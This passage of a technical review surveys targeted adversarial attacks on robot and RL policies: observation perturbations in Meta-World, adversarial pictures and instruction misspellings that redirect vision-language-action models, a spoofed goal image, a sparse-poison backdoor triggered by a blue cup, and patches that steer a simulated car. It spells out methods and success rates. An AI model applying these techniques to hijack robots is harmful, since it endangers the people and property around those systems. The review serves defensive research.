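The demonstrations for each attack came from 20 episodes of a policy fully trained on the attacker's task. The table gives average returns on that task over 50 episodes. SA-RL and PA-AD received the task's true reward function. At each step, the PGD attacker used the target policy and the victim's parameters to search for the perturbation that brought the victim's action closest to the target policy's. The BIA column gives results for the version that sees the victim's actions.

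The last two columns are for the best result from any attack. "Share of gap" is (best attack − random noise) / (target policy − random noise), so 0 means the attack did no better than random noise and 1 means it did as well as an agent trained for the target task. "Goal reached" is how often the target task succeeded by Meta-World's own test.

| Attacker's task | Target policy | Random noise | PGD | PA-AD | SA-RL | BIA | Share of gap | Goal reached |
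|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,255 | 4,505 | 3,962 | 0.99 | 100% |
| Open window | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 493 | 506 | 566 | 0.06 | 12% |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 3,768 | 4,658 | 4,760 | 0.97 | 100% |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 841 | 953 | 1,607 | 1,499 | 1,556 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Close faucet | 4,754 | 897 | 1,092 | 1,241 | 3,409 | 3,316 | 0.65 | 68% |
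| Open faucet | 4,544 | 1,372 | 2,541 | 1,420 | 1,448 | 3,031 | 0.52 | 12% |
| Press handle | 4,546 | 1,865 | 1,994 | 4,726 | 4,625 | 4,631 | 1.07 | 100% |
| Pull handle | 4,442 | 1,426 | 2,198 | 2,065 | 3,617 | 4,268 | 0.94 | 100% |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 589 | 640 | 763 | 1,937 | 2,043 | 0.45 | 50% |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,295 | 3,421 | 3,336 | 0.70 | 68% |

The attacker had nearly complete control in four of the ten tasks and almost none in two. (The share for pressing the handle exceeds 1 because the returns of the policy trained for that task varied widely.) Under random noise, the victims closed the drawer in 22% of episodes and pressed the handle in 2%, but never achieved any of the other goals, such as closing the window or unlocking the door.

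Returns overstate the attacks' success because Meta-World gives partial rewards for getting closer to the goal. On the faucet-opening task, BIA covered half the gap in return, but the robot opened the faucet in only 12% of episodes. No attack made the robot open the drawer.

BIA had a higher average return than SA-RL in seven of the ten tasks, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between episodes. The main exception was opening the faucet, where SA-RL hardly improved on noise. SA-RL succeeded at closing the window in every episode, compared with 72% for BIA. The no-box version of BIA never fell more than about 10% below the version that sees actions. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's deterministic physics, which lets an attacker infer the action from the next state. Four demonstrations worked about as well as 20, but a single demonstration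 did not.

These returns also give a rough estimate of the horizon. Meta-World normally gives at most 10 points per step for 500 steps, a maximum of 5,000. SA-RL scored 4,505 for closing the window, and the missing 495 points correspond to about 50 steps with no reward or 100 steps at half the full rate. The attacker probably had to steer the arm for 50 to 100 steps, then only had to keep the window closed. That is within the range of horizons Lin and colleagues tried with the enchanting attack, but here the attacker reached its goal every time.

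### The victim's habits and the target behaviour

Yamabe and colleagues argue that results were poor for opening the window, opening the drawer and locking the door because the states and actions of the victim's policy differ more from those of the target policy in these tasks than in the others. They don't report a measurement of this difference, and their own results count against the simplest version of the explanation.

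The reported returns match almost exactly when the roles in a pair are reversed, so each trained policy was apparently used twice, once as the victim and once as the target. If so, the attacks for closing and opening the window involve the same two policies. Any distance between those policies that is the same in both directions is equal for the two attacks, so it cannot by itself explain why one covered 99% of the gap and the other 6%. For the drawer, the figures are 97% and 20%.

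The cause must therefore depend on the direction. The obvious candidate is which actions the attacker can force on the way to its goal. A victim that pulls drawers open may already make most of the movements needed to push one shut, but if a victim only pushes, there may be no observation within the budget that makes it hook the handle and pull. This explanation fits the drawer results, including the 22% success rate of random noise. It fits the window results less well, since opening and closing a sliding window take similar pushes in opposite directions.

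The attack's success also depended on where the episode began. When Yamabe and colleagues reduced its budget for closing the window or the drawer, some episodes still succeeded completely while others failed completely. They suspect that certain starting positions require actions the victim rarely takes.

If overall distance were the obstacle, a less skilled target policy might be easier to imitate. Yamabe and colleagues tried targets of three skill levels on four tasks. In the window-opening task, the victim earned 585 points with a target policy that earned 2,076, about the same as the 566 it earned with the expert as target. In the drawer-opening task, the victim earned 1,169 points with a target policy that earned 2,544, less than the 1,556 it earned with the expert as target. The victims did match the weakest targets, but random noise achieved nearly as much. The attack may fail at some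 early movement that every competent policy needs, such as getting hold of the handle, in which case lowering the standard for the rest of the task would not help.

The easiest behaviors to induce were stronger versions of what the victim already did. In another experiment, Yamabe and colleagues deliberately undertrained three MuJoCo robots so that they moved forward at a moderate pace. The attacker's goal was to make them move as fast as fully trained ones. BIA closed 85% to 94% of the gap in return. Ant's return rose from 3,027 to 4,423, against 4,574 for the target policy. SA-RL raised HalfCheetah's return to 4,023, above the target policy's 3,688, because its reward doesn't limit the robot to the target's speed. MuJoCo episodes usually last 1,000 steps, so control doesn't have to fade over a long run when the attacker only wants the victim to do more of what it already does.

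### Why forcing one action at a time falls short

PGD covered about 5% or less of the gap in six of the ten tasks, even though it used the victim's parameters and a complete target policy. A similar approach had worked in Hussenot and colleagues' Atari experiments, but there the attacker could force nearly every action it chose. In Meta-World, Yamabe and colleagues found that the victim's action often remained far from the target policy's even after PGD finished.

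At such a step, PGD forces the nearest action it can, which may still be a bad one. An arm that should move left around a handle but can only go straight ahead will hit the handle, however small the difference between the two actions. An attack that learns from whole episodes can find a different route, where it can force the victim's actions. Small mismatches also bring the arm into states that the target policy never visited in training. PGD still copies the policy's actions there, though they may be poor.

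Yamabe and colleagues also gave PGD budgets of up to 10 standard deviations. In some tasks it still did worse than BIA with a budget of 0.3, and in the drawer-opening task a larger budget didn't help at all. They take this as strong evidence that the attacker must consider future time steps. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because their PGD always takes 30 steps of size ε/30. With a budget of 10, each step moves every number in the observation by 0.33, more than BIA's entire budget, so the search may jump over good perturbations.

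PA-AD is a better comparison because it also uses the victim's parameters to search for each perturbation, but it learns which actions to aim for. With the same budget of 0.3, it covered 92% of the gap on closing the window, compared with 20% for PGD, and 68% on unlocking the door, compared with 3%. Planning evidently made the difference on these two tasks. It helped PA-AD little on the two faucet tasks and on locking the door, where the attack stayed close to the level of noise. On opening the faucet, PGD earned more reward than PA-AD and SA-RL, although none of the three ever opened it.

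### Showing the attacker the far end of the task

An attacker that learns by trial and error also can't find out which perturbations would work near the drawer handle if the attacked arm never gets near it. RAT, the attack by Bai and colleagues, addresses this by training a second agent that does reach the handle.

This agent follows an *intention policy*, which learns the attacker's task from preferences. A judge sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model then learns to assign rewards that predict these choices. If the model's total rewards for the clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

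exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Totals of 3 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. The intention policy trains on the learned rewards and controls the arm without going through the victim.

Meanwhile, the attacker's network learns to make the victim imitate the intention policy. It minimises the average of

w(s) · KL(π∘ν(·|s) ‖ π_int(·|s))

over stored states s, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, π_int is the intention policy and w(s) is a weight for how much the state matters. Another network learns the weights. It adjusts them so that, after the attacker's next update, the victim's actions score higher by the intention policy's own estimates of value. Yamabe and colleagues classify RAT as a white-box attack.

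The stored states come from episodes in which the attacked victim controls the arm for a random number of steps and the intention policy controls it for the rest. The attacker therefore gets data both from the states the victim currently reaches and from those it should reach later.

Bai and colleagues removed these components one at a time and measured the success rate on four tasks. Without the intention policy, it fell from 81–99% to 0–22%. Without the mixed episodes, it fell to 26–68%. Removing the weights had a much smaller effect, lowering the success rate by at most about 11 percentage points and raising it slightly on one task.

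In these experiments, a computer program compared the clips by their true rewards. Bai and colleagues used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons per task. For closing the faucet, the success rate was 70% with 1,000 comparisons and 95% with 5,000. A person would need many hours to make that many comparisons, which is why Yamabe and colleagues call the method impractical. Providing a handful of demonstrations would take much less work.

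### RAT, SA-RL and PA-AD compared

Bai and colleagues tested each attack in two scenarios. In one, the victim had to perform the opposite of the task it had learned. In the other, which they call "manipulation", it had to bring the object within 5 cm of a place far from its usual target.

SA-RL and PA-AD normally minimise the victim's return, so comparing them with RAT unchanged would be unfair. Bai and colleagues therefore gave each of them two other rewards, one from a reward model learned from as many preferences as RAT had and the other an "oracle" that used the true reward. The main text describes the true reward as that of the attacker's task, but an appendix calls it the victim's reward. The main text is probably right about the manipulation scenario, where SA-RL with the oracle reward brought objects to the chosen place up to 100% of the time. It could hardly have done so without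 a reward for that place. This is less certain for the opposite task, where the oracle reward often scored no better than the learned one.

The table shows success rates in per cent, and SA-RL and PA-AD are the oracle versions. The task names in the opposite-task columns appear to refer to the attacker's task.

| Task | Opposite: RAT | Opposite: SA-RL | Opposite: PA-AD | Manipulation: RAT | Manipulation: SA-RL | Manipulation: PA-AD |
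|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 99 | 8 | 9.5 | 87 | 76.5 | 4.5 |
| Door Unlock | 98.5 | 8 | 3 | 97 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Window Open | 77.5 | 15 | 15.5 | 72.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Window Close | 99 | 63 | 38.5 | 72.5 | 99 | 0 |
| Drawer Open | 85.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Drawer Close | 92 | 81 | 88.5 | 76 | 57.5 | 0 |
| Faucet Open | 81.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 84 | 63.5 | 1.5 |
| Faucet Close | 96 | 7 | 19 | 91 | 66.5 | 0 |

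Random noise succeeded in at most 5.5% of trials. RAT had the highest success rate in every opposite task, but in the manipulation scenario SA-RL beat it on Window Close, 99% to 72.5%, and narrowly on Drawer Open. RAT's success rate on Window Close had a standard deviation of 40 points, so some attacks probably succeeded nearly always and others hardly ever. SA-RL did much worse in the manipulation scenario when it used learned rewards, succeeding at most 39.5% of the time on any task.

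RAT achieved a success rate of 85.5% on opening the drawer, while no attack in Yamabe and colleagues' experiments managed it once. The experiments differ too much for this to refute the idea that the victim's habits make the behaviour impossible to induce. Bai and colleagues trained their victims with SAC instead of PPO and used an attack budget of 0.1. They don't mention standardising the observations. If they used Meta-World's raw positions, which are in metres, the attacker could misreport an object's position by 10 cm, while the success tests require an accuracy of between 2 and 7 cm. Their budget, though numerically smaller than Yamabe and colleagues', could then be considerably larger in effect.

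The SA-RL scores differ almost as much. In Yamabe and colleagues' tests, SA-RL closed the faucet and unlocked the door in 68% of episodes, compared with 7% and 8% in Bai and colleagues' tests. Either Bai and colleagues' victims were harder to control, or their SA-RL attackers had learned less well than they could have. RAT's lead may therefore be partly due to weak baselines. Running RAT and BIA on the same victims with the same budget would settle much of this, but Yamabe and colleagues did not include RAT in their comparison.

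Bai and colleagues also attacked two simulated walking robots controlled by Decision Transformers, agents that learn from recorded behaviour and predict actions as a sequence. Under attack, a "cheetah" ran backwards and did a kind of push-up, and a two-legged walker balanced on one foot and appeared to dance. Bai and colleagues show images of these behaviours but give no success rates. The behaviours illustrate an advantage of using preferences, since a judge can recognise a dance more easily than write a reward function for one.

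### Goals that lie farther apart

"Distance" can also mean the physical distance between the victim's goal and the attacker's. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) varied this distance directly in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, but their attacker perturbed the victim's actions, not its observations. The results are therefore only an analogy for observation attacks, because a victim that sees its true position can correct a disturbance at the next step, whereas a false observation may hide the need to correct anything.

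The victims were a simple "point" robot and a harder-to-control "car", both of which had learned to drive to a goal. Whenever the robot reached either its own goal or the attacker's, the simulator placed a new pair of goals at least a given distance apart. Lee and colleagues counted how often the robot reached each kind of goal in 1,000 steps. One type of attacker saw the victim's observations and actions, and the other saw only the victim's actions and the distance to the attacker's goal.

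| Victim and attacker | Attacker's goals reached, minimum distance 0.5 | Minimum distance 1.0 | Minimum distance 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, sees observations | 6.22 | 5.88 | 5.30 |
| Point, sees actions only | 11.12 | 11.28 | 11.30 |
| Car, sees observations | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Car, sees actions only | 5.46 | 5.20 | 4.76 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that success generally falls as the goals move apart. It fell by 10% to 15% in three cases and did not fall for the strongest attack. The counts also varied so much between episodes and victims that the standard deviations are often as large as the averages.

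This small fall may have little to do with the attacker's control over the victims, because the victims also reached their own goals less often. For the point robot and the attacker that saw observations, the attacker's share of all goals reached rose from 70% at the shortest distance to 74% at the longest. For the car and the attacker that saw only actions, it stayed between 53% and 55%. In a further test, unattacked victims also reached slightly fewer goals when the goals were farther apart, 10.9 instead of 11.5, so the robots may just have had longer or more awkward trips. Within this range, moving the attacker's goal away from the victim's reduced the attacker's success very little.

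### Short tasks and small observations

All the Meta-World attacks involve one object and one movement, such as sliding a window or turning a faucet. None requires the arm to finish one job before starting another, such as opening a drawer and then putting something inside. If an attacker had an independent 70% chance of success at each of three such stages, it would complete all three only 34% of the time.

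Yamabe and colleagues ran a small test of longer routes in a maze game called MiniGrid. The victims were again deliberately mediocre, and the attacker tried to make them reach the exit as efficiently as a good player. BIA raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.94 on an 8 × 8 grid and from 0.46 to 0.96 on a 16 × 16 grid, so doubling the width of the maze did not weaken the attack. However, this is much easier than sending the victims somewhere else, because they were already trying to reach that exit.

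In these tests, the observation consisted of the player's coordinates. When Yamabe and colleagues replaced the coordinates with a colour image and allowed changes of up to 3 brightness levels out of 255, BIA and SA-RL lost most of their effect:

| Maze and observation | No attack | SA-RL | BIA | PA-AD | Target policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, coordinates | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
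| 8 × 8, image | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 16 × 16, coordinates | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 16 × 16, image | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

PA-AD's scores show that the image-based victims were still easy to control. BIA and SA-RL both have difficulty learning perturbations for whole images, a problem PA-AD avoids by using the victim's parameters. The attacker's access to the victim therefore mattered far more with images than with observations of 39 numbers.

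## Camera-guided robots, simulated and physical

The simulated arms in Meta-World received exact positions as numbers. A robot in a kitchen or warehouse usually has to work from camera images, which an attacker may be able to alter without getting into the robot's software. A printed picture or a patterned ball in view of the camera changes every image the robot receives. Such an object also changes the world, but it plays no part in the task and affects the robot only through the camera, so it works much like an observation attack. However, a printed picture stays the same whatever the robot does, so the attacker cannot adjust it in response to the robot's actions.

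Most recent experiments of this kind use *vision-language-action models* (VLA models), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements for a robot arm. These models generally learn by imitating experts' demonstrations, as Yang, Liu and colleagues explain in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), so the experiments are relevant to reinforcement-learning agents only by analogy. The analogy is close in that a trained VLA model is a fixed policy, and an attacker who wants to choose its actions faces the same problem however the policy was learned. But a VLA model has learned many tasks and uses the instruction to select one, so the behaviour an attacker wants may already be one that the robot performs on request. A victim trained on a single reward, such as Yamabe and colleagues' window-opening arm, lacks this range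 of learned tasks.

Many of the tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks in four groups (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). The step limit per episode is 220 to 300 in the first three groups and 520 in Long.

### Failures counted as successes

The main measure in these experiments is the *attack success rate*, which usually means the share of runs in which the robot didn't finish its own task, whatever it did instead. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for DURA, an attack that puts a natural-looking picture in the camera's view. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, designs the picture. The attacker either computes gradients through the robot's model (white-box) or only submits images and sees the predicted actions (black-box). The black-box version makes about 200,000 queries per picture by default,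 so the attacker practically needs a copy of the model.

The table gives the percentage of LIBERO runs in which the open-source VLA model OpenVLA failed its task. TMA-NES is an older attack that Han and colleagues adapted to black-box access.

| Picture in view | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 | 23.5 |
| Harmless | 27.0 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 67.0 | 39.5 |
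| TMA-NES | 43.0 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 42.3 |
| DURA, black-box | 100.0 | 96.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| DURA, white-box | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

By this measure, the success rate is 23.5% with no attack and 39.5% with a harmless picture. TMA-NES did barely better than the harmless picture on average, and it did worse on the Object and Long groups. DURA clearly has an effect beyond that of the harmless picture, but in the Long group the failure rate with its black-box version was only 13 percentage points higher than with the picture.

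Han and colleagues also report an average of 79.3% for black-box "physical" patches, which they designed on a model trained with images of real robots but tested in the simulator.

Other attacks on VLA models don't choose an outcome at all. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, asked whether an attacker who sees only the start of an episode can spoil the rest of it. They designed a fixed patch from the first 40 frames, so as to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and make the arm's path more crooked. OpenVLA then failed in 89.1% of runs in the Long group. With only the first 10 frames, it failed in 71.0%. Damage can therefore last for hundreds of steps without any adjustment by the attacker. (The failure counts aren't directly comparable with Han and colleagues'.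 A rival attack caused only 12.0% failures in one of the Long tests, far below the 46.3% that Han and colleagues measured with no patch.)

Yang and colleagues placed a patterned sphere with a radius of 3 cm in the workspace of robots controlled by two other VLA models. Their training objective rewarded task failure, departure from the normal path and abrupt changes of direction. The sphere lowered average task success by 31.2% to 39.9% across 13 simulated tasks, and it also worked on a physical two-armed robot. A robot can fully satisfy this objective by moving erratically and dropping objects, so the result doesn't show whether an attacker can steer the robot.

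### Making an arm hold still

DURA does have a target, a single action that the robot should take whenever the picture is visible. Han and colleagues measure its success by *attack precision*, their name for the action match rate (the share of steps at which the robot's action matches the target). With "don't move" as the target, precision averaged 82.0% for the white-box attack and 67.3% for the black-box attack, compared with 25.0% when no picture was in view. The white-box attack therefore froze the arm at about three-quarters of the steps when it would otherwise have moved, and the black-box attack at a little over half.

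The white-box figure ranged from 61% to 99% across the four groups, even though the failure measure counted every run as a success. Han and colleagues take the comparison as proof that the optimised picture, not just any picture, causes the freezing. But their baseline for precision has no picture. Since a harmless picture raised the failure rate by 16 points, it may well have made the arm hesitate more often too.

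They also printed the picture and tested it on a physical Franka arm whose task was to put a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the picture came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is convincing evidence that the picture caused the arm to stop, but it comes from one task, and they don't report the number of trials. They say that a printed picture also made the arm move forward when it should not have.

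Freezing is unusually easy to sustain. If the arm doesn't move, the next image is almost identical to the last, and a model that always picks its most probable action is likely to stay still again. The attacker doesn't need to plan, and a longer episode is no harder to attack. Putting a bowl on a plate requires the arm to reach, grasp, carry and release, each at the right moment. A picture that produces the same action from every viewpoint can't complete that sequence, however high its precision. Puthumanaillam and colleagues distinguish between making one action persist and redirecting a task for this reason.

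### A false goal for a planning robot

An attacker doesn't have to force each action if the robot plans its own. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on LeWorldModel, a system that learns from recordings to predict the effects of its actions. The system receives a picture of the desired result instead of a written instruction. An encoder network turns this goal image and the current camera image into lists of 192 numbers each. A planner then tests sequences of actions in the learned model, chooses the one whose predicted result has numbers closest to those of the goal, and plans again as new images arrive.

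In the main test, Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. The attacker makes a picture of the same scene with the block somewhere else and runs it through the encoder. PGD then finds a faint perturbation of the real goal image that produces nearly the same encoder output. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters but alters only one image, before the episode begins.

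With no attack, the planner succeeded in 87.0% of 300 episodes. Perturbations of up to 4 brightness levels out of 255 reduced this to 32.3%, up to 8 levels to 21.3%, and up to 16 levels to 19.0%. Replacing the goal image with an undisguised picture of the false goal reduced it to 18.3%, so a faint perturbation was nearly as effective. Random noise of up to 8 levels did not reduce the success rate.

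These figures again measure failures, but Bhosikar and colleagues also recorded where the block ended up. The table gives results for three false goals at a budget of 8 levels.

| False goal | Reached the true goal | Reached the true goal, undisguised false picture | Ended nearer the false goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block moved 17 pixels | 21.3% | 18.3% | 65% |
| Block moved 35 pixels | 7.7% | 7.7% | 64% |
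| Block turned 45° | 25.3% | 28.0% | 47% |

Ending nearer the false goal is a weaker condition than reaching it. In the first row, the true and false goals are about 39 simulator units apart, and a run succeeds if the block ends within 20 units of the true goal at roughly the right angle. A block that barely misses the true goal can therefore be nearer the false one. A block moved at random would also end nearer the false goal about half the time. Still, if no successful run ended nearer the false goal, then about 83% of the failures in the first row did. The corresponding shares for the other two false goals are about 69% and 63%, which is much weaker evidence of steering.

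In a second version, the attacker leaves the goal image unchanged and perturbs the camera images each time the robot plans. This is an observation attack in the full sense. It was about as damaging as the first, lowering success to 25.3% at a budget of 8 levels.

Bhosikar and colleagues also trained a separate network to read the block's position from the encoder's output. At the same budget and with the 17-pixel shift, this network placed the block closer to the false position in 98% of scenes. The attack therefore had almost complete control over where the robot perceived the block to be, but less control over where the block went.

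The difference was larger in another environment, where a robot arm moves a cube. The attack reduced the squared distance to the false goal in the encoder's output by 97%, but success fell only from 70.0% to 53.2%. In 73.2% of the episodes, the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start, and in the rest the planner often failed even without an attack.

All these tests are short. Bhosikar and colleagues, for example, took each goal from a point 25 steps ahead in a recording and allowed 50 steps to reach it. The tests provide little evidence about control over hundreds of steps, though the planner should correct its own errors along the way, like a robot with an altered instruction.

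### Redirecting a whole task through the instruction

Puthumanaillam and colleagues steered the robot most often by misspelling the instruction rather than altering the images. In their main example, changing "stove" to "staove" makes the robot put the bowl on the plate. The altered instruction must not mention the attacker's target and must remain recognisable as the original command. Successful attacks changed three or four characters on average.

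The attack success rate counts a run only if the robot fails its original task *and* the attacker's chosen result holds at the end. The table gives percentages for nine VLA models on LIBERO. The first column of figures shows how often the model reached the attacker's target when told to in plain words. The last three columns cover only the cases in which the model could both reach that target and complete its original task.

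| Model | Reached target when told to | Failed original task | Redirected | Redirected, Long group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 69.4 | 94.6 | 91.8 | 86.0 |
| MolmoAct | 82.1 | 95.7 | 93.4 | 89.9 |
| π0.5 | 91.7 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.9 |
| Octo | 70.8 | 91.5 | 88.6 | 82.5 |
| SmolVLA | 85.4 | 96.1 | 94.7 | 91.7 |
| GR00T-N1 | 92.6 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 91.7 |
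| π0-FAST | 82.9 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 92.4 |
| VLA-0 | 91.9 | 84.4 | 82.8 | 76.7 |

The attack redirected seven of the nine models in more than 90% of these cases, and almost every run that failed its original task also reached the attacker's target. Each model's redirection rate was 3 to 10 percentage points lower in the Long group, which has longer tasks, than in the Spatial group.

Leaving out the cases that a model can't do on request is reasonable for measuring what the misspelling adds, but it makes the rates higher than an attacker would see in practice. In the Long group, OpenVLA reached the target on request only 48.1% of the time, so a redirection rate of 86.0% amounts to at most about 41% of all the cases tried.

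The search procedure is a more serious limitation. Puthumanaillam and colleagues search for a separate misspelling for each episode by testing candidates in that episode from the same starting position, then score the best one with another run from there. For a deterministic model, this only repeats a run that has already worked. The rates therefore measure how often an effective misspelling exists for a known situation, and an attacker who had to choose one before seeing where the objects lay might do worse.

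Their tests on a small physical arm, the SO-100, are more demanding in this respect. They used three of the models and ran 15 trials per condition, moving the objects by up to about 3 cm between trials. They searched for the misspellings for these tests on the arm itself. Success at the original task also collapsed on the arm, and they conclude that the attack carries over to real robots.

This seems to work so well because the misspelling changes the destination, and the model then uses its own skill to move the robot there. In another experiment, Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran a misspelled instruction through π0.5 and replaced the model's internal activity at the misspelled word with its activity for the correct spelling. The movements towards the attacker's target disappeared. The same replacement at words such as "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

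If a reinforcement-learning agent receives its goal as part of its observation, an attacker might be able to mount a similar attack by falsifying that goal. An agent trained for a single fixed task has no other goal to switch to, so the attacker has to force its actions instead, as in the Meta-World experiments.

### A planted trigger on a physical arm

The clearest count of steered runs on a physical robot comes from a *backdoor*, which an attacker plants during training. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), not the group that attacked Atari agents in 2017, trained π0.5 on 200 normal and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. In the poisoned demonstrations, the arm ignores its instruction and moves a blue cup from the table to a white plate. The blue cup is the *trigger*, and the robot should behave normally without it.

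This attack is much stronger than an observation attack because it changes the victim's parameters. The attacker needs poisoned training data and, in this version, control over how the model learns from it. At run time, though, a physical object in view has to lead the robot through a complete task. Huang and colleagues recorded both whether the original task failed and whether the robot completed the attacker's task.

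The table shows how many of the 20 trials for each task had each outcome. A trial counts as steered only if the robot never grasps an object from its original task, so no trial can have two outcomes.

| Original task | Done, no trigger | Done despite trigger | Steered to attacker's task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl onto plate | 14 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Apple into bowl | 14 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Cup into tray | 14 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
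| Longer task with apple, bowl and tray | 6 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Total of 80 | 48 | 8 | 46 | 26 |

The trigger disrupted the original task in 72 of 80 trials, and in 46 of those it also steered the robot to the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues conclude that disrupting a task is easier than making the robot complete one the attacker has chosen.

That is surely true in general, but these 26 runs may not be failures of control. Without the trigger, the robot completed its intended tasks in only 48 of 80 trials (60%). Training on normal demonstrations alone gave a similar 50 of 80, so the backdoor didn't cause the low success rate. A robot that fails this often at its intended tasks will also often fail at the attacker's task, even if it attempts no other task. Its success rate on the attacker's task was 57.5%, almost the same as on its intended tasks.

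The simulated tests support this reading. The same model with the same kind of backdoor was far more competent in simulation, completing 93.2% of its own tasks on average. The trigger disrupted 89.1% of runs, about the same share as on the physical arm, but the robot completed the attacker's task in 80.3% of them, compared with 57.5% on the physical arm.

The apple task fits less well, since the robot reached neither result in 12 of the 20 runs, although it usually completed that task without the trigger. With only 20 runs, this may be chance. Huang and colleagues could have measured how often a normally trained robot succeeds when told to put the blue cup on the plate, since the attack is unlikely to succeed more often than that. Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran this kind of check before each of their attacks.

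Weaker backdoors show a much wider gap between how often they make a model fail and how often they make it complete the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues retrained GoBA, an earlier method, with the same small share of poisoned data. It made the model OpenVLA-OFT fail in 94.2% of runs in LIBERO's Goal group but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%.

Huang and colleagues also split the attacker's task into approaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, releasing it and leaving it stably in place. In the Spatial group, the robot nearly always approached the attacker's object, whichever backdoor was used. With GoBA, the completion rate dropped by 49.8 percentage points between lifting and releasing. With another earlier method, it dropped by 45.0 points between releasing and stable placement. The tracking bound gives early mismatches the most weight when errors grow, but these runs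 completed the early stages and failed in the later, more delicate ones. If the evaluation had stopped at the approach, all the methods would have appeared to give the attacker almost full control.

### Steering a car trained by reinforcement learning

In the driving experiment of *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), the victim is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to drive a simulated car around a track seen from above. The attacker fixes a patterned rectangle to the ground within the victim's view, aiming to bring the car to a chosen place within 25 steps, such as a parked position off the road.

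The attacker knows the victim's policy and trains a second network to predict the next image from the current image and action. The attacker uses this network to compute how changing the pattern would affect the car's position many steps later, and adjusts the pattern until the predicted images are as close as possible to a picture of the car at the target. As the car moves, the rectangle shifts and turns in its view, so a fixed pattern can push the car in different directions at different moments.

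Buddareddygari and colleagues tested the attack on a straight stretch, a left bend and a right bend. In all three scenarios the car reached the chosen place, though it didn't face exactly the right way. Ten random patterns tested in each scenario had much less effect, and on the straight stretch the car drove on. The specific target and the comparison with random patterns show that the attack directed the car and didn't merely distract the agent.

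The experiment is also very small. The attacker prepared each pattern for a single known starting situation and could change its pixels by up to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is barely a restriction. The paper reports the changes in the car's actions and reward, neither of which measures whether the car reached the target. The only evidence on that is the three paths and final images, so there is no target-reach rate.

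Moving the rectangle partly out of view weakened the attack. The time window also had to suit the target, so the attacker had to tune each attack separately. The experiment's 25-step window is within the range in which Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack worked best.

### Getting a navigating robot lost

Most research on attacking robots that navigate buildings has tried to stop them from reaching their destination. In *Consistent Attack*, Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues (2023) studied agents that use camera images to reach a given point in the Habitat simulator. Their attacker adds the same perturbation to every frame, which someone might do in practice by sticking a transparent patch on the lens.

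Such a perturbation doesn't change with the robot's position, but the attacker can design it with the whole route in mind. Ying and colleagues derive a formula for how the victim's expected return changes with the perturbation. The formula gives more weight to steps where the victim's action has more effect on later rewards. The attacker runs the victim under the current perturbation, estimates this gradient from the routes it takes and adjusts the perturbation to lower the return. A simpler version uses only whether the victim reached its goal. Both versions significantly reduced the victim's performance.

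The derivation would work equally well with a reward for reaching a place the attacker chose. Ying and colleagues aimed only to keep the victim from its goal, and one constant perturbation probably could not do much more. To lead a robot to a particular room, the same perturbation would have to cause a left turn at one junction and a right turn at the next. Buddareddygari and colleagues' rectangle looks different from different places, so its effect could at least vary as the robot moves.

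*AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacked agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. It added smooth noise resembling fog or dust on the lens, adjusted by trial and error without access to the agents' parameters. An attack counted as successful if the agent followed the directions with clear images but failed with the noise. The success rate was 49.70% against HAMT, an agent trained for such tasks, and 65.96% and 87.30% against two versions of MapGPT, which relies on a general-purpose language model. The search also favoured noise that left the agent further from its destination, but it did not steer the agent towards a particular wrong place.

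*Safety of Embodied Navigation*, a 2025 survey, lists a targeted attack on an agent that follows written directions. The attacker optimises the appearance of three-dimensional objects to make the agent behave as the attacker wants. The survey calls research on attacks against navigating agents relatively limited.

### Laboratory robots and deployed systems

None of these works documents an attack on a deployed reinforcement-learning system. The physical tests used research robots, and the driving and navigation tests ran in simulators. In most of the tests, the network's output went more or less directly to the motors. A deployed vehicle may well have other software between the network and the motors, which can reduce the attacker's control even if the attack on the network succeeds completely.

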